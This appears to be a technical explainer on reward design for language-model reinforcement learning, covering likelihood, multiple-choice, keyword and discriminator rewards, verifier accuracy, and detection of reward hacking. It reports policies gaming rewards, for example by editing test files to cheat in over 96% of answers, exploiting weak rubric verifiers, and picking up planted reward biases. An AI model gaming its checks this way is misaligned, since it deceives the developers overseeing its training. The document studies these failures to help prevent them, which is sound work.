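Published novels, expert answers and recorded preferences already contain human judgments of quality. Developers can turn these judgments into a reward without having a model grade each rollout. Researchers have tried four ways: rewarding reasoning that makes a known good answer more likely, turning preferences into multiple-choice questions, searching rollouts for features of a reference text, and training a model to distinguish rollouts from human writing.

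### Reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely

VeriFree, the method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, starts from ordinary RLVR, in which an answer y earns 1 if it equals the reference answer y* and 0 otherwise. If the policy sampled many answers to a question x after the same reasoning z, the average reward would be the probability it gives to the reference:

average reward for reasoning z = Σ p(y | x, z) × [1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] = p(y* | x, z)

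After the policy writes its reasoning, the software can append the reference answer and compute the probability that the policy assigns to it in a single pass. The policy doesn't generate its own answer, so there is none to check.

Suppose one rollout's reasoning about the sum of the primes gives 77 a probability of 0.9, and another's gives it 0.4. A checker that scores one sampled answer from each would reward them equally 42% of the time and reward only the worse one 4% of the time. VeriFree always gives them rewards of 0.9 and 0.4. The researchers prove that when only one wording of the answer is correct, VeriFree's updates match a checker's on average and are never noisier.

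VeriFree also trains the policy to write the reference answer after its reasoning, and weights this part of the update by the same probability. Suppose the reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples" but the correct answer is 6. The policy is unlikely to write 6 after that reasoning, so VeriFree gives this example very little weight. Training at full weight would teach the policy to write 6 after reasoning its way to 7.

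On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, VeriFree raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's score from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for training with General-Reasoner's verifier. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two methods scored about the same, at 46.9% and 47.0%, so VeriFree's main advantage is not having to run a verifier.

The length of the reference is a much bigger obstacle than its single correct wording. Adding equivalent answers to a mathematics dataset improved results only slightly. But the references in the main experiments all had fewer than seven tokens, whereas a reference story might have 300. If the policy gave each of those tokens a probability of 0.9, which is unrealistically high, the whole story would have a probability of 0.9^300, or about 2 × 10^−14. Better reasoning that raised each token's probability to 0.91 would increase the reward by less than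 a trillionth.

The logarithm of the probability, which would rise from −31.6 to −28.3, avoids this. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses this reward to get graded feedback where a verifier would return only 1 or 0. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on short mathematical answers and on long instruction responses and proofs. Both worked on short answers, even though the logarithmic version trains the policy on the reference at full weight, which the VeriFree researchers suspected would promote poor reasoning. The policy learned nothing from plain probabilities on long answers.

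The logarithm did work on long answers, but only as well as training the model to imitate the references. The policy had more or less gone back to imitation, since its written reasoning shrank until almost nothing was left. Measures to keep the reasoning longer made the results worse. Many words in a long text follow from the words just before them, whatever the reasoning was. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), which surveys such rewards, describes a possible remedy that gives more weight to the reference tokens whose probabilities vary most between rollouts.

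### Planning the next chapter of a novel

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, applied the idea to fiction by rewarding a plan. They used 30 books published in or after 2024, 22 of them for training. The policy reads a sketch of the whole story, a summary so far, character sheets, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about them and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the starting model then measures how much the plan helps to predict the chapter that the author really wrote:

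improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is an average over tokens, so it doesn't shrink toward zero as the text gets longer. If the plan lowers perplexity from 20 to 19.7, the improvement is 1.5%. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 for one between 0.05% and 1%, 0.9 for one between 1% and 2%, and 1 for one of 2% or more. These thresholds are low because useful plans were rare at first. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model's plans made prediction slightly worse on average.

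The frozen copy also writes the new chapters from the plans. People who work in creative writing compared chapters from different versions. The estimated probability that they preferred the trained version was 76.5% against chapters written without a plan and 64.7% against chapters written from an untrained model's plans. Each estimate rests on only 20 comparisons, so the second preference could easily be due to chance. Improvement in perplexity had a real but weak correlation (0.33) with people's choices. In early trials, people almost always preferred the author's own chapter to a model's.

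This reward gives no credit for a good chapter other than the one the author wrote. The synopsis reduces this problem by giving the policy a rough outline of what has to happen, but a bare prompt for a short story doesn't include one.

### Preference pairs as multiple-choice questions

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) turns about 20,000 preference pairs into multiple-choice questions. The policy receives the prompt and both answers in random order, reasons about which is better, and puts A or B in a box. A program compares the letter with the recorded preference. J1 learned to judge from similar pairs, but this policy will be used to write answers, and the researchers hope that learning to recognize good answers will help it produce them.

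Training on these questions alone made the policy's responses very short, presumably because it only ever had to write a boxed letter. The Baidu researchers therefore added ordinary prompts scored by a reward model, using 5% of a second dataset and giving this part of the objective a weight of 0.1. The method as tested still uses a judging model, though sparingly.

| Training of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model | Average over seven benchmarks |
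| --- | --- |
| None | 32.66 |
| Direct preference optimization on the same pairs | 33.77 |
| Reward model on all general prompts | 37.47 |
| Multiple choice, plus the small reward-model share | 40.76 |

Direct preference optimization makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without reinforcement learning. Its low score suggests that the preference data alone doesn't explain the gain. But the seven benchmarks use different scales, and almost half of the 3.29-point lead over the reward model comes from one of them, AlpacaEval 2.0. No run used only the small reward-model share, so the comparison can't show how much that share contributed. With a model that hadn't been trained to reason, the lead was only 0.50 points.

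These questions never give the policy feedback on its own writing. They are also easy to answer correctly for bad reasons. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) points out that when there are only a few possible answers, a model can earn rewards by chance while writing plausible reasoning. If the policy guesses on all eight rollouts, about four will be right. GRPO's update is strongest at that split, and it reinforces whatever reasoning preceded the correct guesses. A policy could also learn to pick the longer answer if people had usually preferred it.

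### Keywords and style checks from a reference text

A program can score a piece of writing by checking it for things found in a good example. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a method called RLVRR. Before training, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that an answer to each prompt should cover and picks keywords of one or two words for each point from the reference answer. It also writes short Python functions that check features of style, such as length and formatting, and gives each function a weight. During training, only the keyword checks and style functions score the rollouts.

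The content score depends on the order of the keywords. The software lists every keyword occurrence in the reference and in the rollout, and finds the longest sequence that appears in both lists in the same order. It divides the length of this sequence by the length of the longer list. Suppose the keywords for one point in a ladder story are "ladder", "gate" and "apology", once each and in that order:

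- A rollout with "ladder", "apology" and "gate" shares an ordered sequence of two and scores 2/3 = 0.67.
- A rollout that repeats "ladder" six times before "gate" and "apology" scores 3/8 = 0.38.

The division discourages padding. When the researchers instead rewarded the share of keywords that appeared anywhere, the policy wrote extremely long answers to include more of them, and its average score on five instruction-following benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

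That 31.1 came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model trained on 10,000 prompts. Training on the same prompts gave 28.8 with a leading reward model, 28.3 with GPT-4o-mini judging against rubrics, and 27.5 with a likelihood reward. Keyword and style checks added only 0.71% to the time per training step, compared with 8.28% for the reward model. Plain imitation came closer, at 30.5, when it used ten times as many references, but it also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test, which keyword training didn't.

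None of the five benchmarks tests fiction. Keywords suit explanations much better than stories, because most good answers to a request for an explanation have to mention the same things. The policy also learns to cover what its reference covered. GPT-4o-mini wrote the references in the main experiment, and when Llama 3 70B supplied both the references and the checks, the average dropped to 28.9.

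### Learning from human demonstrations

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell human answers from the policy's. The reward multiplies its output by a checkable reward:

reward = [1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0] × probability that a human wrote it

A bug fix has to pass its tests and also look like something a programmer would have written. An answer that fails the tests gets a reward of 0, however human it looks. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, but only on rollouts that passed the tests, so it can't rely on obvious failures to distinguish the policy's fixes from human ones.

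The discriminator is a learned verifier in the broad sense, since a model produces the score, but it isn't prompted to pick the better answer or given criteria for doing so. Its training labels record where each text came from, so they require no human judgment. The score reflects quality only through the choice of demonstrations.

A calculation shows how this works against sameness. An ideal discriminator that knew only a story's tone would give it a score of

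human share of that tone / (human share + policy's share)

About 10% of the human stories in the experiment had an ominous tone, while training on a judge's preferences alone pushed the policy's share above 50%. At exactly 50%, an ominous story would score 0.10/0.60 = 0.17 and any other story would score 0.90/1.40 = 0.64, so ominous stories would become less common. Once the policy's share fell to 10%, both kinds would score 0.5 and training would no longer favor either.

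In bug fixing, the combined reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as human ones. Training on the tests alone gave similar accuracy, but the policy tended to rewrite whole programs. In another task, the policy could cheat by changing the file that tested its answer. Training on those tests led to cheating in over 96% of answers, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the discriminator, the rate was 1%. A tenth of the demonstrations also included cheating, so the examples don't have to be perfect, but the large majority were honest.

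In story writing, the share of stories that GPT-5.5 judged better than a human-written one rose from 2% to 22%. But the "checkable" part of the reward came from another LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which compared each story with a human one. Training with the discriminator alone is the fairest test of rewarding fiction without a judging model, and the result was disappointing. The stories stayed varied and close to human ones, but the win rate barely improved.

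The method is also hard to run well. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Damani and colleagues instead showed the discriminator only Gemini's summary of each story's plot, style and tone. They also stopped updating the discriminator whenever its accuracy passed 80%, so it wouldn't get too far ahead of the policy.

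### The same story under each reward

The ladder story from earlier has a limit of 200 words. In the reference story, the man returns the ladder eleven years late and finds that his neighbor has bought a new one. The policy writes a different but equally good story, in which the neighbor has died and his daughter doesn't recognize the ladder.

| Reward | Likely result for the new story | What the developer needs | How a policy could game it |
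| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood of the reference | Low, because its plan doesn't help predict the reference | A good story for each prompt | Fill the plan with phrases common in such stories |
| Multiple choice | None, because the policy only chooses between existing stories | Pairs with reliable preferences | Guess, or pick the longer story |
| Keywords and style | Low for content, full for length | One or more good stories for each prompt | Put the keywords in order in a story that makes no sense |
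| Discriminator and word count | High if it resembles human stories | Many good human stories | Copy surface signs of human writing |

The likelihood and keyword rewards depend most on the individual reference, and both would push the policy away from the new story. Extra references help if they differ in plot, but Jiang and colleagues gained only 0.4 points from three references instead of one on their more predictable tasks. Multiple choice needs only a reliable preference between two stories. The discriminator penalizes a new plot least, because it compares the policy's stories with a whole body of human writing. The version in the table, whose only check is a word count, is my own combination. The weak result for the discriminator alone suggests that this version would produce varied stories more readily than good ones.

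A policy can game all four, but only the discriminator adapts in response. If the policy starts ending every story with the same line, that line soon becomes evidence that a model wrote it, and the reward for it falls. A keyword list or a frozen copy of the starting model would keep rewarding the same trick until a developer noticed.

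## How accurate the verifier has to be

Every checker and verifier described so far makes mistakes, and removing the last of them can take a great deal of work or money. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on whether the mistakes are random or follow a pattern the policy can learn.

### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, whatever else the answer contains. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, its expected reward is

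expected reward = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the expected reward is 0.1 + 0.7p. Raising the success rate from 0.5 to 0.6 then raises the expected reward by 0.07, compared with 0.10 with a perfect verifier. A higher success rate still earns a higher expected reward as long as a + b is below 1. If a + b equals 1, the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and if a + b is above 1, it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

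Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does to GRPO. On average, the advantage of a correct rollout exceeds that of a wrong one by

(1 − a − b) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The errors change σ too, so hard problems lose more than 30% of their signal. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, the difference falls from 2.00 to 1.41, which is 70%. On one that it solves 10% of the time, the difference falls from 3.33 to 1.86, or 56%. More than half of the accepted rollouts on the harder problem are wrong (9 of every 17). The update still favors correct answers because the verifier is eight times as likely to accept each one.

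Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up, as long as a + b stays below 1. In their model, if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the policy's remaining errors eventually fall as the inverse square of the training time, so cutting them to a tenth takes about three times as many steps. If the verifier rejects any correct answers, the same reduction takes about ten times as many.

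To test the turning point, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when a + b was below 1 and fell when it was above. The derivation also predicts the same final accuracy for every noise level below 1, but the model was trained for only two passes through the data, too few to confirm this. The derivation leaves out GRPO's cap on probability ratios and predicts that rewards assigned by coin toss change nothing, yet such rewards improved a Qwen mathematics model by 21 points in the experiment on spurious rewards.

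Plesner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on coding tasks in which random errors in up to 20% of the rewards cost only about one point of performance. Developers who know the error rates can also correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* replaces the observed reward with

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted rollout gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14, so correct answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0. But standard GRPO cancels this correction because it rescales rewards within each group, so 1.29 and −0.14 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in the update without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

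Their other correction needs only b, which is easier to estimate. A small language model rechecks some of the answers the rule-based checker rejected, and the share it overturns gives the estimate. An accepted rollout gets a weight of b and a rejected one b − 1. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 25.2% on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 41.1% after training on the uncorrected checker, and 43.1% with this correction. Training directly on an LLM judge's verdicts reached only 29.6%. Cai and colleagues don't isolate the reason, but rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while a judge also accepts wrong ones.

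### Errors the policy can provoke

All of this assumes that a and b are constant. A verifier might accept 80% of ordinary correct answers and about 6% of ordinary wrong ones, but 90% of all answers that open with a certain confident phrase. If the policy uses the phrase in 5% of its answers, a test before training would give a value of about 0.1 for a and 0.2 for b, the same as for the harmless random errors above.

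Training changes those error rates because they depend on the policy as well as the verifier. A wrong answer with the phrase earns an average reward of 0.9, while a correct answer without it earns 0.8, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every answer contains it, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1. Because they add up to 1, the reward no longer carries any information about correctness.

Real judges have weaknesses of this kind. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which verifiers accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that began by announcing a step-by-step solution. They account for such cases with an extra term, the covariance between the verifier's errors and the features of an answer that the update would reinforce. This covariance is zero for random errors. When it is not zero, correcting only for the average error rates leaves some of the bias.

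They also ran an experiment in which errors depended on the format of the answer. The simulated verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in a standard format and 45% of those in a riskier one, such as a decimal or an answer without a box. The two error rates summed to at most 0.65, so the simple formula predicts slow improvement. Instead, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score fell from 20.3% to 17.6% after training. With either correction it reached over 31%, so in this case correcting with average error rates undid most of the damage. The experiment covered only one small model and one artificial pattern of errors, and it remains unclear why the model fell below its starting point.

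### A weak and a strong verifier over a long run

The exposure calculation described earlier predicts which single flaw a policy will exploit first. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured the combined effect of all such flaws during rubric training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The runs differed only in the prompts and the model that graded responses against the rubric.

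The researchers chose a weak and a strong verifier by comparing candidates with the majority verdict of a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong verifier, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

If the weak verifier's errors were random, they would slow training without reversing it, because its error rates are well within the range the formula allows. False positives made up 10.3% of all its medical verdicts and false negatives 6.8%. If a quarter of the criteria were actually met, about the share that the panel credited before training, then the false positive rate is a = 0.103/0.75 = 0.14 and the false negative rate is b = 0.068/0.25 = 0.27.

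To see what happened instead, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) 25 training steps apart on 300 test prompts. They looked only at criteria that the training verifier had just begun to credit:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a credit doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel model accepts it.

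Under the weak verifier, the share of credited progress that no panel model recognized rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, this rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. With the weak verifier in medicine, the rate for larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

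HealthBench scores, graded by yet another model, show when the medical runs diverged:

| Training step | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 50 | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

For the first 50 steps, the choice of verifier made no difference. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain, while the training reward kept rising.

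### How verifiers misread criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model describe why the verifier had erred in each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and sorted the descriptions into three types. The bicarbonate rubric from the medical example can illustrate them:

- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts, and the verifier accepts an answer that meets only some of them. The rubric asks for about 150 mEq over four hours, and the answer gives the dose without the time.
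- **Implicit content treated as explicit (34.6%).** The verifier fills in something that the answer never states. The rubric asks why the first correction is only partial, and the answer recommends a partial correction without giving a reason.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The verifier accepts a related idea or the right general topic. The rubric asks for the base deficit to be interpreted as severe acidosis, and the answer talks about acid-base balance in general.

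The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were almost the same for both verifiers, in both fields and throughout training. A stronger verifier of the same kind therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

### A warning signal in the policy's own probabilities

Panels of frontier models are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a sign of trouble that needs no outside judge. Their self-internalization gap compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in front of it:

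1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test prompt.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers with the rubric in its instructions.
3. Compute the same average for the same answers with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

The gap is normally negative. If the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. When the policy starts to exploit the verifier's errors, its answers without the rubric stop moving toward the ones it would give with the rubric and may move away from them.

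This only works if the rubric-guided answers are good, and they were. In medicine, the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak verifier never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap and the panel's reward had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97, and they peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training verifier's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no indication that training should stop earlier. Using the gap to decide when to stop had only a modest benefit, though. With the weak verifier in medicine, at three policy sizes, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training reward peaked. The gap also doesn't measure the quality of the rubric, since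 a policy that had perfectly absorbed a bad rubric would have a gap close to zero.

### A strong verifier with an incomplete rubric

The 500 medical comparisons from the strong-verifier run show how serious that limitation is. With the rubric, the three panel models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts, and without it they preferred the untrained policy's on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

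| Quality | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% went to criteria for avoiding errors and unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became almost three times as long and contained more false claims.

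The overall rating given by GPT-5.4 fell less with a better verifier. In medicine, it fell by 0.95 with the strong verifier and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65, respectively. On prompts from HealthBench, whose rubrics put more weight on avoiding mistakes, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

The instructions for judging without a rubric told the models to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favors the untrained policy's shorter answers, and no physicians compared the two sets of answers. Mahmoud and colleagues also describe the link between rubric weights and lower quality as a correlation, because they didn't train on rebalanced rubrics.

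### Cheap verifiers in medicine, law and finance

Four months later, Plesner and colleagues at Handshake AI published seemingly opposite results. They screened 52 models as rubric graders, chose 12 to train Qwen3 policies of up to 8 billion parameters, and had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the trained policies.

Besides HealthBench, they used PRBench, a collection of legal and financial tasks with rubrics written by experts. PRBench's criteria also have positive and negative weights, but the score used as the reward always lies between 0 and 1:

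score = (points earned − sum of negative weights) / (sum of positive weights − sum of negative weights)

If a rubric has criteria worth +8, +4 and −6, a reply that meets the first and the last earns 2 points. PRBench's formula scores it (2 + 6)/(12 + 6) = 0.44, while HealthBench's gives 2/12 = 0.17. A blank reply would score 0.33 under PRBench's formula because it avoids the mistake that the −6 criterion penalizes. Scores on the two benchmarks therefore aren't comparable.

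The table shows how well some of the verifiers agreed with the three frontier graders, measured by F1 score (1 is perfect agreement), and how the 8-billion-parameter policy scored after training with each verifier. The medical columns cover HealthBench's hard tasks.

| Verifier | Medical F1 | Medical score | Finance F1 | Finance score | Legal F1 | Legal score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
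| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 34 | 0.80 | 46 | 0.83 | 42 |
| GPT oss 120B | 0.79 | 31 | 0.76 | 38 | 0.76 | 37 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 28 | 0.68 | 45 | 0.73 | 41 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 34 | 0.75 | 45 | 0.81 | 41 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 8 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 29 | 0.66 | 45 | 0.71 | 41 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 21 | 0.41 | 34 | – | – |
| No training | – | 16 | – | 23 | – | 30 |

Agreement was enough to identify the worst verifier in finance, LFM2 24B, but not to rank the others. In medicine, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had the same F1, yet one trained a policy that tied for the best score and the other trained a policy that did worse than no training. In finance, Qwen3 Next 80B had one of the lowest F1 scores but trained a policy that scored within a point of the best.

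Plesner and colleagues summarize such comparisons as the share of the available improvement that a verifier captures. On the hard medical tasks, the untrained policy scores 16 and the best trained policy scores 34, so a verifier that raises the score to 28 captures 12 of the 18 available points, or two thirds. Gemma 4 26B captured 95% on average across the three fields, two levels of difficulty and three graders, and its grading cost 98.8% less than that of the frontier graders.

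But they picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, so the 95% doesn't show that anyone could have identified it in advance. Choosing the verifier whose scores correlated best with the frontier graders' would have captured 85%. Always choosing the cheapest would have captured 82%, though only 46% on HealthBench's full mix of tasks. The saving covers only grading. Nobody trained a policy with a frontier grader, so the comparison can't show whether doing so would have produced a better policy.

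### Why agreement predicts so little

F1 treats every verdict alike, but GRPO uses only the differences between rollouts for the same prompt. Suppose a rubric has eight equally weighted criteria, of which rollout A meets five and rollout B meets four. One verifier wrongly credits both rollouts with the same two criteria. It makes four errors in 16 verdicts, but its totals of 7 and 6 still rank A above B. A second verifier makes only two errors: it misses a criterion that A meets and credits B with one that B fails. Its totals are 4 and 5, so it trains the policy to favor the worse rollout.

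The reference is also imprecise. All three frontier graders agreed on only 81.5% of criteria in one sample, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 84.4%. Gemma 4 31B agreed with the frontier graders on about 86%, so a more accurate verifier had little room to show an advantage.

Agreement can still be informative. When Plesner and colleagues left out the Qwen3 8B verifier, accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in policy scores that they could attribute to the choice of verifier. When they included it and looked only at the 8-billion-parameter policy, no measure of agreement accounted for more than about 10% of this variation.

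The collapsed runs are the main reason to distrust a screening test. With Qwen3 8B as the verifier, policies of all three sizes fell below their starting scores on the hard medical tasks, so the problem wasn't only that a model was judging itself, and the cause remains unknown. With LFM2 24B as the verifier, the smallest policy declined most, and its average answer shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49.

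### How far the findings can be reconciled

The cheap verifiers in Handshake AI's experiments were not necessarily as weak as Scale AI's weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, which was not among the 12 verifiers Handshake AI used. Prices have fallen so far that a cheap verifier today can be more accurate than GPT-4o-mini. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the cheapest in the Handshake AI experiments, agreed with Scale AI's panel on 90% to 91% of criteria, almost as often as the strong verifier did.

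Differences in run length explain more of the apparent conflict. Plesner and colleagues measured their policies at step 99 in medicine and step 49 in law and finance. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained for up to 475 steps, with a similar number of prompts per step. At step 100, their policies trained with the weak and strong verifiers were only about one point apart on HealthBench, and the one trained with the weak verifier was still improving. If they had stopped there, they might also have concluded that a weak verifier was good enough.

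Their measures differ as well. Plesner and colleagues graded the trained policies with the same kind of rubrics that had supplied the reward, so their scores can't show damage from an incomplete rubric. The length of the answers suggests that such damage may have occurred. In law and finance, average answers grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just below the 5,000-token limit, whichever verifier supplied the reward. By the end, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of the answers, depending on the run. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same growth in policies whose overall quality was falling, though longer answers may also be more thorough.

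Scale AI's and Handshake AI's results still conflict on GPT-OSS-120B. It was Scale AI's strong verifier, but in Handshake AI's comparison it trained the worst or second-worst policies in finance and law. Truncation may explain this, since the share of cut-off answers in its finance run rose from 9% to 96%. The conflict could also be due to chance, because neither team repeated its runs under controlled conditions with different random seeds. For the same reason, a difference of two or three points between verifiers isn't reliable evidence that one is better.

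There is no published threshold for how accurate a verifier must be. About 83% agreement was enough for 200 steps of medical training but not for 450. A training run failed with a verifier that was 77% accurate on the hard medical tasks but went well with one that was 79% accurate.

### Choosing a verifier

The choice therefore has to rest partly on training results. A developer can keep the cost down by ruling out bad candidates before training and saving the expensive models for occasional checks:

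1. **Remove the clearly bad candidates.** Have people or several frontier models grade a few hundred of the policy's own answers, and drop any verifier that does little better than chance. Calculate a as a share of wrong answers and b as a share of correct ones, since percentages of all verdicts can hide a high error rate.
2. **Compare rankings within groups.** Sample eight rollouts for each of about 50 prompts and check whether the candidate and the reference place the same rollouts above the group's average. This is closer to what GRPO uses than agreement on single criteria.
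3. **Look for errors with a pattern.** Compare error rates for long and short answers, different formats and stock phrases. A verifier with more errors that look random may be safer than one with fewer errors that all favor the same trick.
4. **Run short trials with the two or three cheapest survivors.** Plesner and colleagues put a run with their 8-billion-parameter policy at about 24 GPU-hours. Fifty to 100 steps can expose a collapse like those caused by Qwen3 8B and LFM2 24B, but not the slow decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found.
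5. **Check the long run with a stronger grader.** At the prices that Plesner and colleagues recorded, grading 300 answers with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $40 per checkpoint, a small fraction of the cost of grading every rollout with it. If the exploitation rate climbs or the stronger grader's scores stop rising, go back to the best checkpoint and try a better verifier. The self-internalization gap can fill in between these checks.
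6. **Compare answers without the rubric.** Ask people who know the subject whether they prefer the trained policy's answers to the untrained policy's. If they don't, and the stronger grader still reports progress on the rubric, buying a more accurate verifier won't help, because the fault is in the rubric.

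## Detecting and limiting reward hacking during training

Even a carefully chosen verifier has flaws that a policy may take several hundred training steps to find. The usual sign of reward hacking is that the training reward keeps rising while an independent measure of quality stalls or falls. Developers need to track both, because a plateau in quality alone may only mean that the policy has learned all it can.

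### The over-optimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) showed that as a policy optimizes harder against a learned reward model, a more trustworthy score rises, peaks and then declines. Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in rubric training in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts.

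The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell much more steeply, from 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. By then GPT-4o-mini accepted 89.5% of the science criteria and Sonnet accepted 46.0%. In almost all the disagreements, only GPT-4o-mini accepted the criterion.

A gap between two judges' scores at a single checkpoint is weak evidence of reward hacking, because one judge may simply be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness can't explain why one judge's scores fall during training while the other's rise. Sonnet's errors may also have changed as the policy's style changed, so it helps to read the answers. Late in training, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit.

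### Planting a bias to see when hacking starts

In an ordinary run, nobody can observe true quality, and the judge has many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as

score = quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking means that the average bias term grows while average quality stays level or falls. To track the two separately, they planted a bias of their own. One judge scored the answer against the rubric, a second looked for a particular feature, and the reward was

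reward = rubric score + 0.5 × [1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0]

Researchers planted a reward bonus for answers with a particular feature and trained Qwen3-4B to see whether it would exploit the bonus. An answer with a rubric score of 0.6 that had the feature would earn 1.1, more than a perfect answer without it. They tested four features, which were certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. They trained the model with each feature on two datasets, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. They dated the start of hacking to the step where the bonus had become a noticeable part of the average reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers.

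| Dataset | Planted preference | Start of hacking | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | Three-part format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |

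The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, compares how often good and bad answers had the feature. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Within each dataset, hacking started later when the ratio was lower, probably because ordinary training also reinforces features that accompany good answers. A run can therefore show no visible hacking for 450 steps and still develop it later.

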